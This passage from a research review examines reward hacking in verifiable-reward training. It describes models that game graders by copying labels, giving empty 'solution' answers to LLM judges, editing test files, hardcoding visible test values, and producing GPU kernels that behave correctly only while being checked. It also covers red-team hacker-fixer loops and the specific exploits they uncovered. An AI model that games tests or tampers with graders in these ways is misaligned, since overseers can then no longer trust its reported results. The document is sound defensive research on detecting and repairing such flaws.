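This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between finished models, because the runs differed only in the verifier. It shows that the stricter verifier prevented the shortcut, but not that it can remove one a model has already learned, since neither run switched verifiers partway through. Helff and colleagues also point out that they tested one small model on one kind of puzzle.

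### Why new names work when new puzzles don't

Every SLR-Bench puzzle already had its own trains and labels, but the shortcut worked on all of them because the model reads the labels before it answers. It can copy the labels in a new puzzle the same way.

Let x be a puzzle, π(x) the model's answer, and V a verifier that returns 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. With ordinary verification the reward is

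V(x, π(x))

The shortcut makes this 1 for every x, so drawing more puzzles can't lower its average. With the stricter verifier, the reward is

V(Φ(x), π(x))

where Φ replaces the names. The puzzle changes inside the grader, but the answer still comes from the original x. The model never sees the new names, so it has nothing to recognize and can't adapt its answer to them. Only an answer that is correct under both sets of names earns the reward. Unlike ordinary domain randomization, this method varies something after the policy has finished acting.

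The renaming has to be unpredictable, because if train 0 always became t1, a model in training could eventually learn to write its list with the new names. Jakobi's light-seeking robot similarly came to rely on a constant amount of noise.

The designer also has to know of a change that keeps good answers correct and makes bad ones fail. Such a change is easy to find for logic puzzles, since the name of a train should never affect the rule, but harder to find for an essay or a software project.

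Even for the train puzzles, renaming doesn't catch every kind of list. A model could describe each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of all its cars, then join the descriptions with "or". This answer contains no names, so it would pass after renaming as long as no westbound train fitted one of the descriptions. It would still be a list of examples, and it would probably fail on new trains. Testing the answer on trains the model hasn't seen would expose it, if the designer can label them correctly.

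### Empty answers that satisfy a judge

A simple program can't check the answers to some questions, because a correct answer can take too many forms. For these questions, developers often give a second language model the question, a reference answer and the trained model's response, and use it to judge whether the response agrees with the reference.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a flaw in such judges that they discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had begun to give responses of fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). These were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

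They then tested ten empty responses on a range of judges, using questions from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general knowledge and reasoning. Some responses were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the others were generic opening phrases or the word "solution" in several languages. None of them answers any question, so a sound judge should reject them all.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
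|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge, a specialized judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a specialized judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a specialized judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The highest rate in the table is for Llama 3 70B, which accepted a blank space as the answer to 95.1 percent of problems from a difficult mathematics competition. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different rates.

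Qwen2.5-72B accepted the word "solution" as an answer to between 69 and 91 percent of the questions in each of the five benchmarks, so a single response worked on most questions. The training run collapsed because a model earns more reward by repeating that word unless it can answer a larger share of the questions correctly.

The flaw is less uniform than a program bug. On average, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7 percent of the empty responses on one general benchmark but 28.2 percent on the competition problems. General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8 percent of MATH questions but a full stop on only 1.3 percent. A model could therefore learn which empty response is accepted for which kind of question.

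Asking the judge more than once is not a reliable defence. Zhao and colleagues told judges to reason before deciding and took the majority of five verdicts. The average acceptance rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. A majority vote corrects mistakes that vary from one verdict to the next, but if a judge is usually wrong about a response, the majority verdict will usually be wrong too.

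### Teaching the judge to reject openings

Zhao and colleagues propose fixing the judge by training it on more examples of empty answers. They randomly picked 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. Another language model wrote a step-by-step answer to each, and they kept only the first sentence, which typically restates what the problem asks. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and trained new judges on the original set plus these sentences. None of the added sentences matched the ten test responses.

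The new judges accepted almost none of the empty responses. The smaller one, based on Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 0.1 percent on average and 2.9 percent at most, and it still agreed closely with human judgements of ordinary answers. The 20,000 extra examples account for only part of the improvement. Training the same base model on the original 160,000 examples alone, which produced Multi-sub RM, had already reduced the average from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. Adding the extra examples lowered the average to 0.1 percent and the highest rate from 11.5 to 2.9 percent.

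These results come from a fixed list of ten responses, whereas a model in training keeps trying new ones. Zhao and colleagues searched for text similar in meaning to the known phrases and found more that worked. GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases on 16.1 percent of grade-school arithmetic problems. Blocking a list of known phrases would therefore not be enough, and the repaired judge might also have weaknesses that this search didn't find.

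A simpler change was to hide the question from the judge, so that it compared the response only with the reference answer. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the average acceptance rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On one of the general benchmarks, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues recommend this change for mathematics, but warn that in other subjects judges often need to see the question.

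### Random inputs for GPU programs

Graders for code usually run it on test inputs, and varying those inputs is an obvious defence against programs that store the expected output. Benchmarks for GPU kernels show how well this defence works. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. Faster kernels make it cheaper to train and run AI systems, so developers have tried using language models to write them.

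KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 such tasks. Each comes with a working reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. *CudaForge* (2025) explains that a new kernel counts as correct if it compiles and its outputs match those of the reference on every test case. Its performance is its speed relative to the reference. The same scoring rule applies to every task.

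Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, used language models to search for fast kernels. In each round the models wrote new kernels, using some of the earlier correct ones as examples to improve on. This method is closer to Jakobi's evolutionary search than to reinforcement learning. On 200 KernelBench tasks, the kernels it found were on average 3.13 times as fast as the reference. When Lange and colleagues left out the tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49.

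Their tables list 88 flawed tasks. In 74 of them, the reference program is inefficient or does unnecessary work, according to a language model they used to review the code. In 22, the output hardly changes when the input does. Some tasks have both faults.

One task shows why random inputs can't always help. It averages several numbers into one and then applies softmax, which rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1. One kernel skipped the calculation and output 1, running 124 times as fast as the reference. Its output is correct for every possible input, so no test input can expose it. The flaw is in the task, whose long calculation always has the same result.

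In another task, the reference multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row by one number, but the reference used a slower method. A kernel that used the simpler method computed the product correctly and was 51 times as fast, mainly because the reference was so slow.

Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, to deal with these problems. It tests kernels with several random starting states and different input shapes, measures running time in more than one way, and uses new tasks taken from realistic applications. The table shows which kinds of flaw the varied inputs can address.

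| What earns an undeserved score | Where the flaw is | Can varied inputs expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel stores results for the test inputs | Too few test inputs | Yes |
| The kernel assumes particular network weights | Same starting state in every test | Yes, with new starting states |
| The kernel works, or is fast, for only one input shape | One shape in every test | Yes, with new shapes |
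| The kernel skips a calculation whose result is constant | The task | No |
| The kernel beats a wasteful reference | The reference program | No |
| Errors are too small to notice because the correct outputs are close to zero | The tolerance of the correctness check | Usually not |
| Work on the main processor dominates the measured time | The timing code | No |

In the first three rows, the kernel depends on a feature of the test that the designer can change. Varied inputs work here for the same reason as renamed trains, because the kernel is finished before the grader draws the inputs. They would work less well if the kernel could recognize the test inputs while running and return stored results.

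The last four rows need other repairs, such as a better reference, a stricter tolerance or more careful timing. If the correct outputs of a task all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the check tolerates errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass on every input. Lange and colleagues excluded tasks with outputs in that range. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 also came from excluding tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of random inputs.

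Varying the input shape did reveal a milder dependence on the test. Lange and colleagues optimized kernels for speed on a single input shape and then timed them on others. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage on the new shapes, while those for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept it. The simple kernels still did the intended calculation, but the search had tuned them to the one shape used to time them.

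## How training responds to shared and task-specific grader errors

Training on thousands of generated tasks could weaken the effect of a grader's mistakes, because a wrong answer that passes on one task may fail on the next. It could also give a model thousands of chances to practise a trick that passes on all of them. Experiments from 2026 have produced both results, depending largely on whether the grader accepts the trick on most of the tasks where the model tries it.

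### How updates from different tasks add up

RLVR often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples several answers to each task, and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. GRPO usually also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but the example below leaves that step out. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A wrong answer that the grader accepts has the same advantage as a correct answer to the same task.

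Suppose a model samples ten answers per task: four correct, one that uses a trick and five other wrong answers. If the grader accepts the trick, five answers pass, the average reward is 0.5 and the trick's advantage (its reward minus the average) is +0.5. If the grader rejects it, four pass and its advantage is −0.4. One network answers all the tasks, so these updates change the same parameters. Over ten tasks, the updates reinforce the trick overall if the grader accepts it on five (5 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.4 = +0.5) and discourage it if the grader accepts it on only four (4 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.4 = −0.4).

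As the model improves, the trick needs wider acceptance. With eight correct answers, one trick and one other wrong answer, the trick's advantage is +0.1 where it passes and −0.8 where it fails. It now has to pass on nine tasks out of ten to gain anything. If V is the share of answers that pass on each task and u is the trick's universality, its average advantage is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

A trick that passes on every task never has a negative advantage. Adding tasks with the same flaw therefore only gives the model more practice at the trick, while adding tasks whose graders reject it discourages its use.

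The formula assumes that the model tries the trick equally often on every task. If the model instead uses it only on tasks where it passes, which makes it a conditional exploit, the trick gets no negative updates, however few those tasks are. Li and colleagues account for this by replacing u with the share of the model's uses of the trick that fall on tasks where it passes. They also weight each task by how strongly an update on it changes the model's behaviour on the task in question.

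### One wrong answer shared by up to 64 tasks

Li and colleagues tested the effect on a network of 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Each of the 64 tasks was to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers were the two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each task, the grader accepted the correct product and one wrong string. The researchers varied how many tasks shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, but kept the number of grader errors constant.

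Supervised training first taught the network to answer correctly 44 percent of the time and to occasionally give the wrong strings that the grader accepts. The hack fraction, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, started at an average of 12.8 percent across tasks.

A known theorem predicts that it should stay there. Many RLVR methods penalize the model for moving away from its starting point π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty and r the reward, the best policy for a task x gives each answer y a probability

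π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

All accepted answers have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative proportions unchanged. If the starting model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and an accepted wrong one 10 percent, a very small β raises these to about 75 and 25 percent. The wrong answer becomes more common but still makes up a quarter of accepted answers.

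The theorem describes the best policy under the penalty, which ordinary training may not reach. In the main experiments, which had no penalty, the composition did change. The table gives the change in the hack fraction in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. Adam is a standard optimizer, and the step size controls how far each update moves the parameters.

| Training method | Wrong string accepted on one task | Same string accepted on all 64 |
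|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size chosen by the grader's score | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, next larger step size | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, eight samples per task | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The final hack fractions behind the +2.8 ranged from 2 to 56 percent, with a median of 11, slightly below the starting value. At the two largest step sizes, training ruined accuracy and amplified even the one-task string in all ten runs. Whether hacking rises or falls therefore depends partly on the step size, but hacking was higher for widely shared strings at every step size where training converged.

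To test whether shared parameters caused this, Li and colleagues gave each task its own copy of the network, and the effect of universality almost vanished. Even with one string accepted on all 64 tasks, the hack fraction fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9 percent.

In the main experiment, the network had learned to give each wrong string mostly on the tasks that accepted it. The researchers also trained a network that gave the string about equally often on all tasks. Training suppressed the string in this network even when half the tasks accepted it, as the formula predicts when the pass rate exceeds one half.

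The last experiment compared two ways to repair a grader that accepted two wrong strings on each task, one common to all tasks and one specific to that task. Removing the common string eliminated as many errors as removing all the task-specific ones. After training, accuracy was 98.7 percent with the common string removed and 90.9 percent with the task-specific strings removed. At the next larger step size, the gap grew from 8 to 38 points. The grader's score was at least 97.3 percent in every case, so someone monitoring only the reward would not have noticed the difference.

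Adding the penalty from the theorem can make results worse. For the one-task string, a strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting value instead of letting it fall, which lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

A grader that errs at random gives the model nothing to learn. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the language model Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks from a collection called MBPP. Each time a task came up, they inverted the test results for all its sampled answers with probability p. This turns an advantage A into −A, so the expected advantage is

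(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20 percent, the average update is 60 percent of its normal size and is still in the correct direction. The models' average score with correct tests was 89.0 percent. Noise of up to 20 percent lowered it by less than one point and 30 percent lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty at 20 percent is wide enough to include a loss of 2.9 points. Scores fell substantially at 40 percent and above.

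*Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), gives a more general rule. If a grader accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, regardless of content, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks to J = 1 − a − b. As long as J is positive, learning should be slower but go in the right direction. The survey cites an exception, a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4.

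In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grader errors with systematic ones, which depend on a property of the answer. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers from Reasoning Gym and deliberately corrupted the grader. The table shows the percentage of new sums each model got right on one attempt.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
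|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10 percent off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

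Systematic rejection did little harm because the models could avoid whatever caused it. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning arithmetic. Systematic acceptance did much more harm. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly sound reasoning and then had little reason to improve. When it accepted any answer containing "python", they wrote imitation code followed by an invented output.

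Each run used 32,000 different sums, and each sum appeared in only one training step. This variety gave no protection because the keyword passed on every sum.

The damage from rewarding a keyword depended on how common it was before training and on the quality of the answers that contained it. Egashira and colleagues measured quality as the average advantage that answers containing a phrase would get from a correct grader. Among phrases that went with worse answers, rewarding the common ones led to collapse, while the rarer ones tended to disappear. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of OLMo's answers before training, and rewarding it left the model with 2 percent of its answers correct. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative advantage but appeared in only 5.9 percent of answers, and the model dropped the phrase and reached 89 percent correct. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never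 wrote "python" at all, so a grader that rewarded the word did it no harm.

Models also exploited a trigger less when its reward was unreliable. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct grader. When it was rewarded 80 percent of the time, it delayed learning substantially but no longer caused complete collapse. The averaging argument applies to the grader here because correct answers were rewarded every time and so earned more on average than the trigger.

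### Weak tests on particular programming tasks

Real test suites also make systematic errors, but the errors often differ from task to task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured their effect in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis and success criteria. One group of models trained on 250 MBPP tasks with the original suites of about three tests per task. The other trained on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps per group.

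About 15 percent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Close to half of those (47.6 percent, with an interval of 36 to 61) were wrong, while many of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. The original suites raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher on 292 other tasks. Zhang puts the upper bound on that difference at 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point limit he had set in advance.

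The errors were persistent, since a suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs had a positive advantage. Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded programs didn't grow. Zhang found that untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and concludes that the suites selected existing mistakes and did not teach new ones. Two other small models gave similar results. Runs of 800 steps showed no growth either, though a modest rise could easily have gone undetected in one of the two models.

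This is close to the filter prediction, but it doesn't show the suppression that Li and colleagues found for one-task strings. They suggest that the false positives stayed contained because each was specific to one task, but they haven't tested this on Zhang's data.

### A test file that the model can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a flaw shared by every task. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both, so it can earn the reward by making the test always return "true" or by changing the target. A separate check, not used in training, records whether the model solved the original problem.

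The models could exploit the loophole on all 4,000 training problems, but only two of the eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not exploited it and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2 percent) that cheated.

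The models still rarely cheated after fine-tuning, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In two of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheating peaked at 80 to 90 percent of answers during training and exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, despite the same fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78 percent of the problems.

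The cheating also spread to tasks with a different weakness. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the researchers showed the models up to three tests and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These solutions typically copied expected values from the visible tests into the program, which the models had not practised in the number game. The percentages are approximate because agreement between the monitoring model and human judges was only moderate to substantial.

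### Why training tolerates some errors and amplifies others

These results are compatible, because the studies reward different things.

| Study | Grader error | Where the same behaviour passes | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards inverted at random | Nowhere reliably | Small loss up to 30 percent noise |
| Zhang | Gaps in test suites | Mostly one task | Higher reward, little change in ability |
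| Egashira and colleagues | Keyword accepted | All tasks | Plateau or collapse if the model learns to use it |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Test file can be changed | All tasks | Near-total cheating in some models |

Random grader errors don't consistently reward any behaviour, so their effects on training largely cancel out. A gap in one task's tests rewards the same mistake every time, but that mistake seldom helps on other tasks. A grader that can be fooled by a keyword or an edited test file rewards the same behaviour on every task, so the updates accumulate. The error rate alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The original MBPP suites wrongly passed many programs from the start, while the "python" grader made few mistakes until the model began writing that word.

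A grader flaw shared across tasks is harmless if the model never tries to exploit it, which explains why six models didn't cheat in the number game without fine-tuning. Training can reinforce cheating only if the model occasionally succeeds at it, and fine-tuning on about 190 examples was enough to produce those successes.

### Small models and planted flaws

The evidence that shared parameters spread an exploit comes from one tiny network with planted errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that effects their formula leaves out are about as large as the one it describes, and that nobody has estimated universality in the leaky suites or the number game. The formula can therefore help identify which flaws deserve attention, but it can't yet predict how often a large model will exploit them.

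Other studies support the plateau and collapse results. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, but their experiment also used planted keywords and simple sums. Models have also collapsed by exploiting flaws that nobody planted, as in the run that ended in stock opening phrases. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which training against a model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

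Zhang's reassuring result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and at most 800 steps, and he does not claim that it holds beyond those conditions. A larger model might learn habits that work across many weak test suites, such as writing programs that handle only the usual test cases. It might also learn to exploit the grader only on tasks with weak tests.

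## Searching for shared flaws before training

Generating more tasks is a poor way to find a flaw that all of them share. Suppose an ordinary attempt triggers the flaw with probability p. The chance that at least one of N attempts triggers it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, whether the attempts are all on one task or on N different tasks. If p is one in a million, one attempt on each of a thousand new tasks gives about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the flaw. Even if an attempt triggered it, the grader would record a success, so the tester would have no reason to look closer.

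A useful search has to try behaviour that is much more likely to fool the grader and check the result by some other means. Running a policy in a second physics engine, or testing an answer on a renamed copy of its puzzle, provides this second check, but only for behaviour the policy already shows. The table compares four methods that also test other behaviour.

| Method | What the tester changes | What it can detect | What it misses |
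|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier fuzzing | The answers, by altering them in known ways | Wrong answers that the grader accepts | Errors outside the chosen alterations, and exploits that take several actions |
| Attack by language models | The agent's goal, from doing the task to passing without doing it | Exploits of the grader and of the files and programs around it | Exploits beyond the attacking model's ability or budget |
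| Repeated attack and repair | The grader, after each successful attack | Also exploits that appear only after earlier repairs | The same, and honest solutions that a repair wrongly blocks |
| Planted flaws | The environment, by adding a flaw and a monitor | How often a model uses that flaw | Every flaw that nobody planted |

### Wrong answers made to order

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of odd or malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to graders for RLVR. Ray's program starts from a task with a known answer and produces responses by fixed kinds of alteration. An arithmetic response may contradict itself, or mention the right number without giving it as the final answer. A tool call, a structured message that a language model sends to operate another program, may name the wrong tool. Code may work only on the visible tests. The alteration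 determines whether each response is correct, so nobody has to judge it afterwards.

Ray wrote a deliberately faulty grader and a stricter one for each kind of task and ran both on the same responses. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Kind of task | Wrong responses per run | Accepted by the faulty grader | Most effective repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83% | Requiring a marked final answer |
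| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | Checking the values in the call |
| Code | 100 | 56% | Ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests |

The stricter graders accepted none of the wrong responses. But Ray designed both the graders and the alterations, so this result shows only that these graders catch the errors on Ray's list.

Ray also tested three open-source tools, with less clear-cut results. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number in a sentence but had no marked final answer, so whether this is a defect depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones, though it could read fewer formats. The third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls but had parsed none of them, so the test doesn't show how it would treat a readable but wrong call.

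Trial and error finds simple faults quickly. Ray ran a search that picked from a fixed pool of responses and received only the reward as feedback. It found an exploit of the faulty arithmetic grader within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. A model that has to produce such responses itself could take longer.

The experiments ran in plain Python on a local computer without a graphics processor. Most of the effort in fuzzing is therefore likely to go into choosing alterations and writing a stricter grader for comparison.

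### Telling models to cheat

An agent that controls a computer can change the files and programs that the grader relies on. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had language models look for such exploits in five benchmarks of terminal tasks, where an agent works by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were told to pass each task's check without doing the work, and they couldn't read the grader's code.

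The agent passed in 4,848 attempts, and a language-model judge classed 3,632 of these, about 75 percent, as exploits. The researchers manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit and found no false alarms. They released the attempts as a dataset called Terminal Wrench. Because they told the models to cheat, the results show how many tasks a model can exploit, not how often it would do so unprompted.

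The published counts of exploitable tasks differ. The dataset's title, from April 2026, gives 331. In June, Zhong and colleagues reported 323 out of 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 409 out of 1,860, or 22 percent.

The June and October papers share most of their authors. Both report the same attacking models and the same 3,632 exploits, so newly discovered exploits can't explain the increase. Both also count 238 exploitable tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. The whole increase is in the Terminal-Bench family, a group of overlapping benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose from 13 to 47 of its 89 tasks.

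Neither paper explains this. The researchers may have changed how they count tasks that appear in several benchmarks. But counting duplicates separately should also have raised the total number of tasks, and that total fell by 108. Until they publish a reason, the audit supports a range of 16 to 22 percent overall. The two figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0, 15 and 53 percent, are too far apart to be useful.

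### How far an exploit carries

If one exploit works on many tasks, a single repair may be enough for all of them. Zhong and colleagues report that similar exploits, such as reading answers from unprotected files or replacing a system program with a fake, recurred across tasks and benchmarks. They give examples but don't count how many types of exploit recur and how many occur in only one task.

In another experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of eight known exploits, all of which tamper with software that the grader depends on. The model tried each exploit once on each of 77 terminal tasks. Success rates ranged from 17 to 87 percent, depending on the exploit. These rates only roughly measure how universal each exploit is, because about a tenth of the passing attempts were probably honest solutions, and some failures may have come from clumsy attempts rather than sound graders.

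At one extreme, all 100 of the simplest tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU programs, use the same grading code, so an exploit of its timer can work on every one. At the other extreme, Zeng and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to diagnose disks from their data but used their file names instead. That program is useless elsewhere, although the habit of looking for clues in file names could help on other tasks.

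### Repairing a grader and attacking it again

Zhong and colleagues used the same kind of attack to repair graders automatically. One model attacks the grader, another changes the grader to block the exploit, and a solver then attempts the task honestly to check whether the task is still possible. If the honest attempt passes, the attacker starts again on the repaired grader.

On KernelBench, the researchers also shared repairs between tasks. The final grader for one task included repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. The success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76 percent to zero.

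An attack success rate of zero can be misleading, because a grader that rejects everything also rejects every attack. To save compute, the researchers had used a fixed reference program as the honest solver. The program never used a standard method of submitting GPU code, so running it didn't reveal that the repairs had blocked that method. After the fifth round, the grader rejected all of Gemini's unguided attacks, but also all of its honest solutions. When the researchers relaxed the excessive checks in that version, 98 percent of the honest solutions passed, but so did 61 percent of the attacks. Starting with the eighth round, the relaxed grader accepted nearly all the honest solutions and none of the attacks.

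The results on 77 terminal tasks were weaker, even though a language model acted as the honest solver. The success rate of unguided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39 to 17 percent, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 percent.

Zeng and colleagues extended the procedure. Before the attacks begin, a program moves grading into a fresh copy of the environment and transfers only the files the agent is supposed to produce, so the agent can no longer tamper directly with the grader's programs. The attacking model may read the grader's code and has three tries per round. Each repair must pass a review of whether it changes the task, a replay of known honest solutions, and a fresh attempt by a model that has seen neither the grader nor a reference solution. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds.

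The attacker and repairer were the weaker models GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers then tested the repaired graders with three stronger models. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results as percentages of attempts.

| Test | Benchmark | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without the grader's code | Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
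| | SETA, 155 tasks | 90.1 | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| | KernelBench, 53 tasks | 93.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Attack with the grader's code | Terminal-Bench | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| | SETA | 98.9 | 95.1 | 74.2 |
| | KernelBench | 98.1 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Honest attempts that passed | Terminal-Bench | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| | SETA | 95.3 | 96.3 | 90.3 |
| | KernelBench | 98.7 | 100 | 98.1 |

Repair did little to lower honest solvers' pass rates on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench. The largest drop was on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent. The checks on repairs were necessary, because without them Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench fell to 71.2 percent. The researchers had selected Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the attack rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

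Separation also helps distinguish shared exploits from task-specific ones, because it makes the same kind of change to every task. Given descriptions of the eight known exploits, Opus 5 succeeded in 95.4 percent of attempts on the original Terminal-Bench tasks and 18.3 percent after separation. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, it still succeeded in 96.1 percent of attempts after separation. Most tasks therefore had other weaknesses, either in their own checks or in the choice of files to transfer.

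The full procedure cost an estimated $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench, not counting some model calls. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports similar gains from repeated patching. It found at least one major flaw in each of ten widely used benchmarks. Within three rounds, patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 percent on benchmarks without fatal design flaws.

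### Why one repair is seldom enough

Many tasks have several independent exploits. In one SETA task, an agent had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Attacking models passed by faking the installed software, the running process, or the program that reports the sizes. A fix for one exploit could leave the other two open.

Other exploits emerge only after a repair. One KernelBench task in the study by Zeng and colleagues is to write a faster program for averaging numbers. The attacker began by tampering with stored reference results. After three repairs closed off the files it was using, it wrote a program that returned correct results while the grader checked them and worthless ones while the grader measured speed. This is a conditional exploit, but it depends on the stage of the test rather than the variant of the task.

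The next repair was to check the output of every timed run. The attacker then computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. Giving each run a new input stopped this, and the next three attacks failed. Randomization inside the grader removed an exploit that depended on repeated inputs. But in a separate test, Opus 5 did the calculation in a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure, which new inputs can't prevent.

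To test whether repetition helps, the researchers also collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated Terminal-Bench grader and repaired the grader once, with the same checks on repairs. When Opus 5 had the code, it could still exploit the grader in 83.3 percent of attempts after the single repair, compared with 63.1 percent after repeated repair. The single repair cost about $25 for 105 tasks, compared with $153 for repeated repair, so the larger budget may explain part of the difference.

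Rounds after the fifth mainly helped against attackers who could read the code. Without the code, Opus 5's success rate fell from 30.1 to 13.1 percent in the first five rounds, then only to 12.1 percent by the fifteenth. With the code, its success rate fell from 96.1 to 72.9 percent in the first five rounds and kept falling to 63.1 percent.

Some flaws cannot be fixed by changing the grader's code. Zhong and colleagues mention a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the test environment would have to change.

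### What three failed attacks prove

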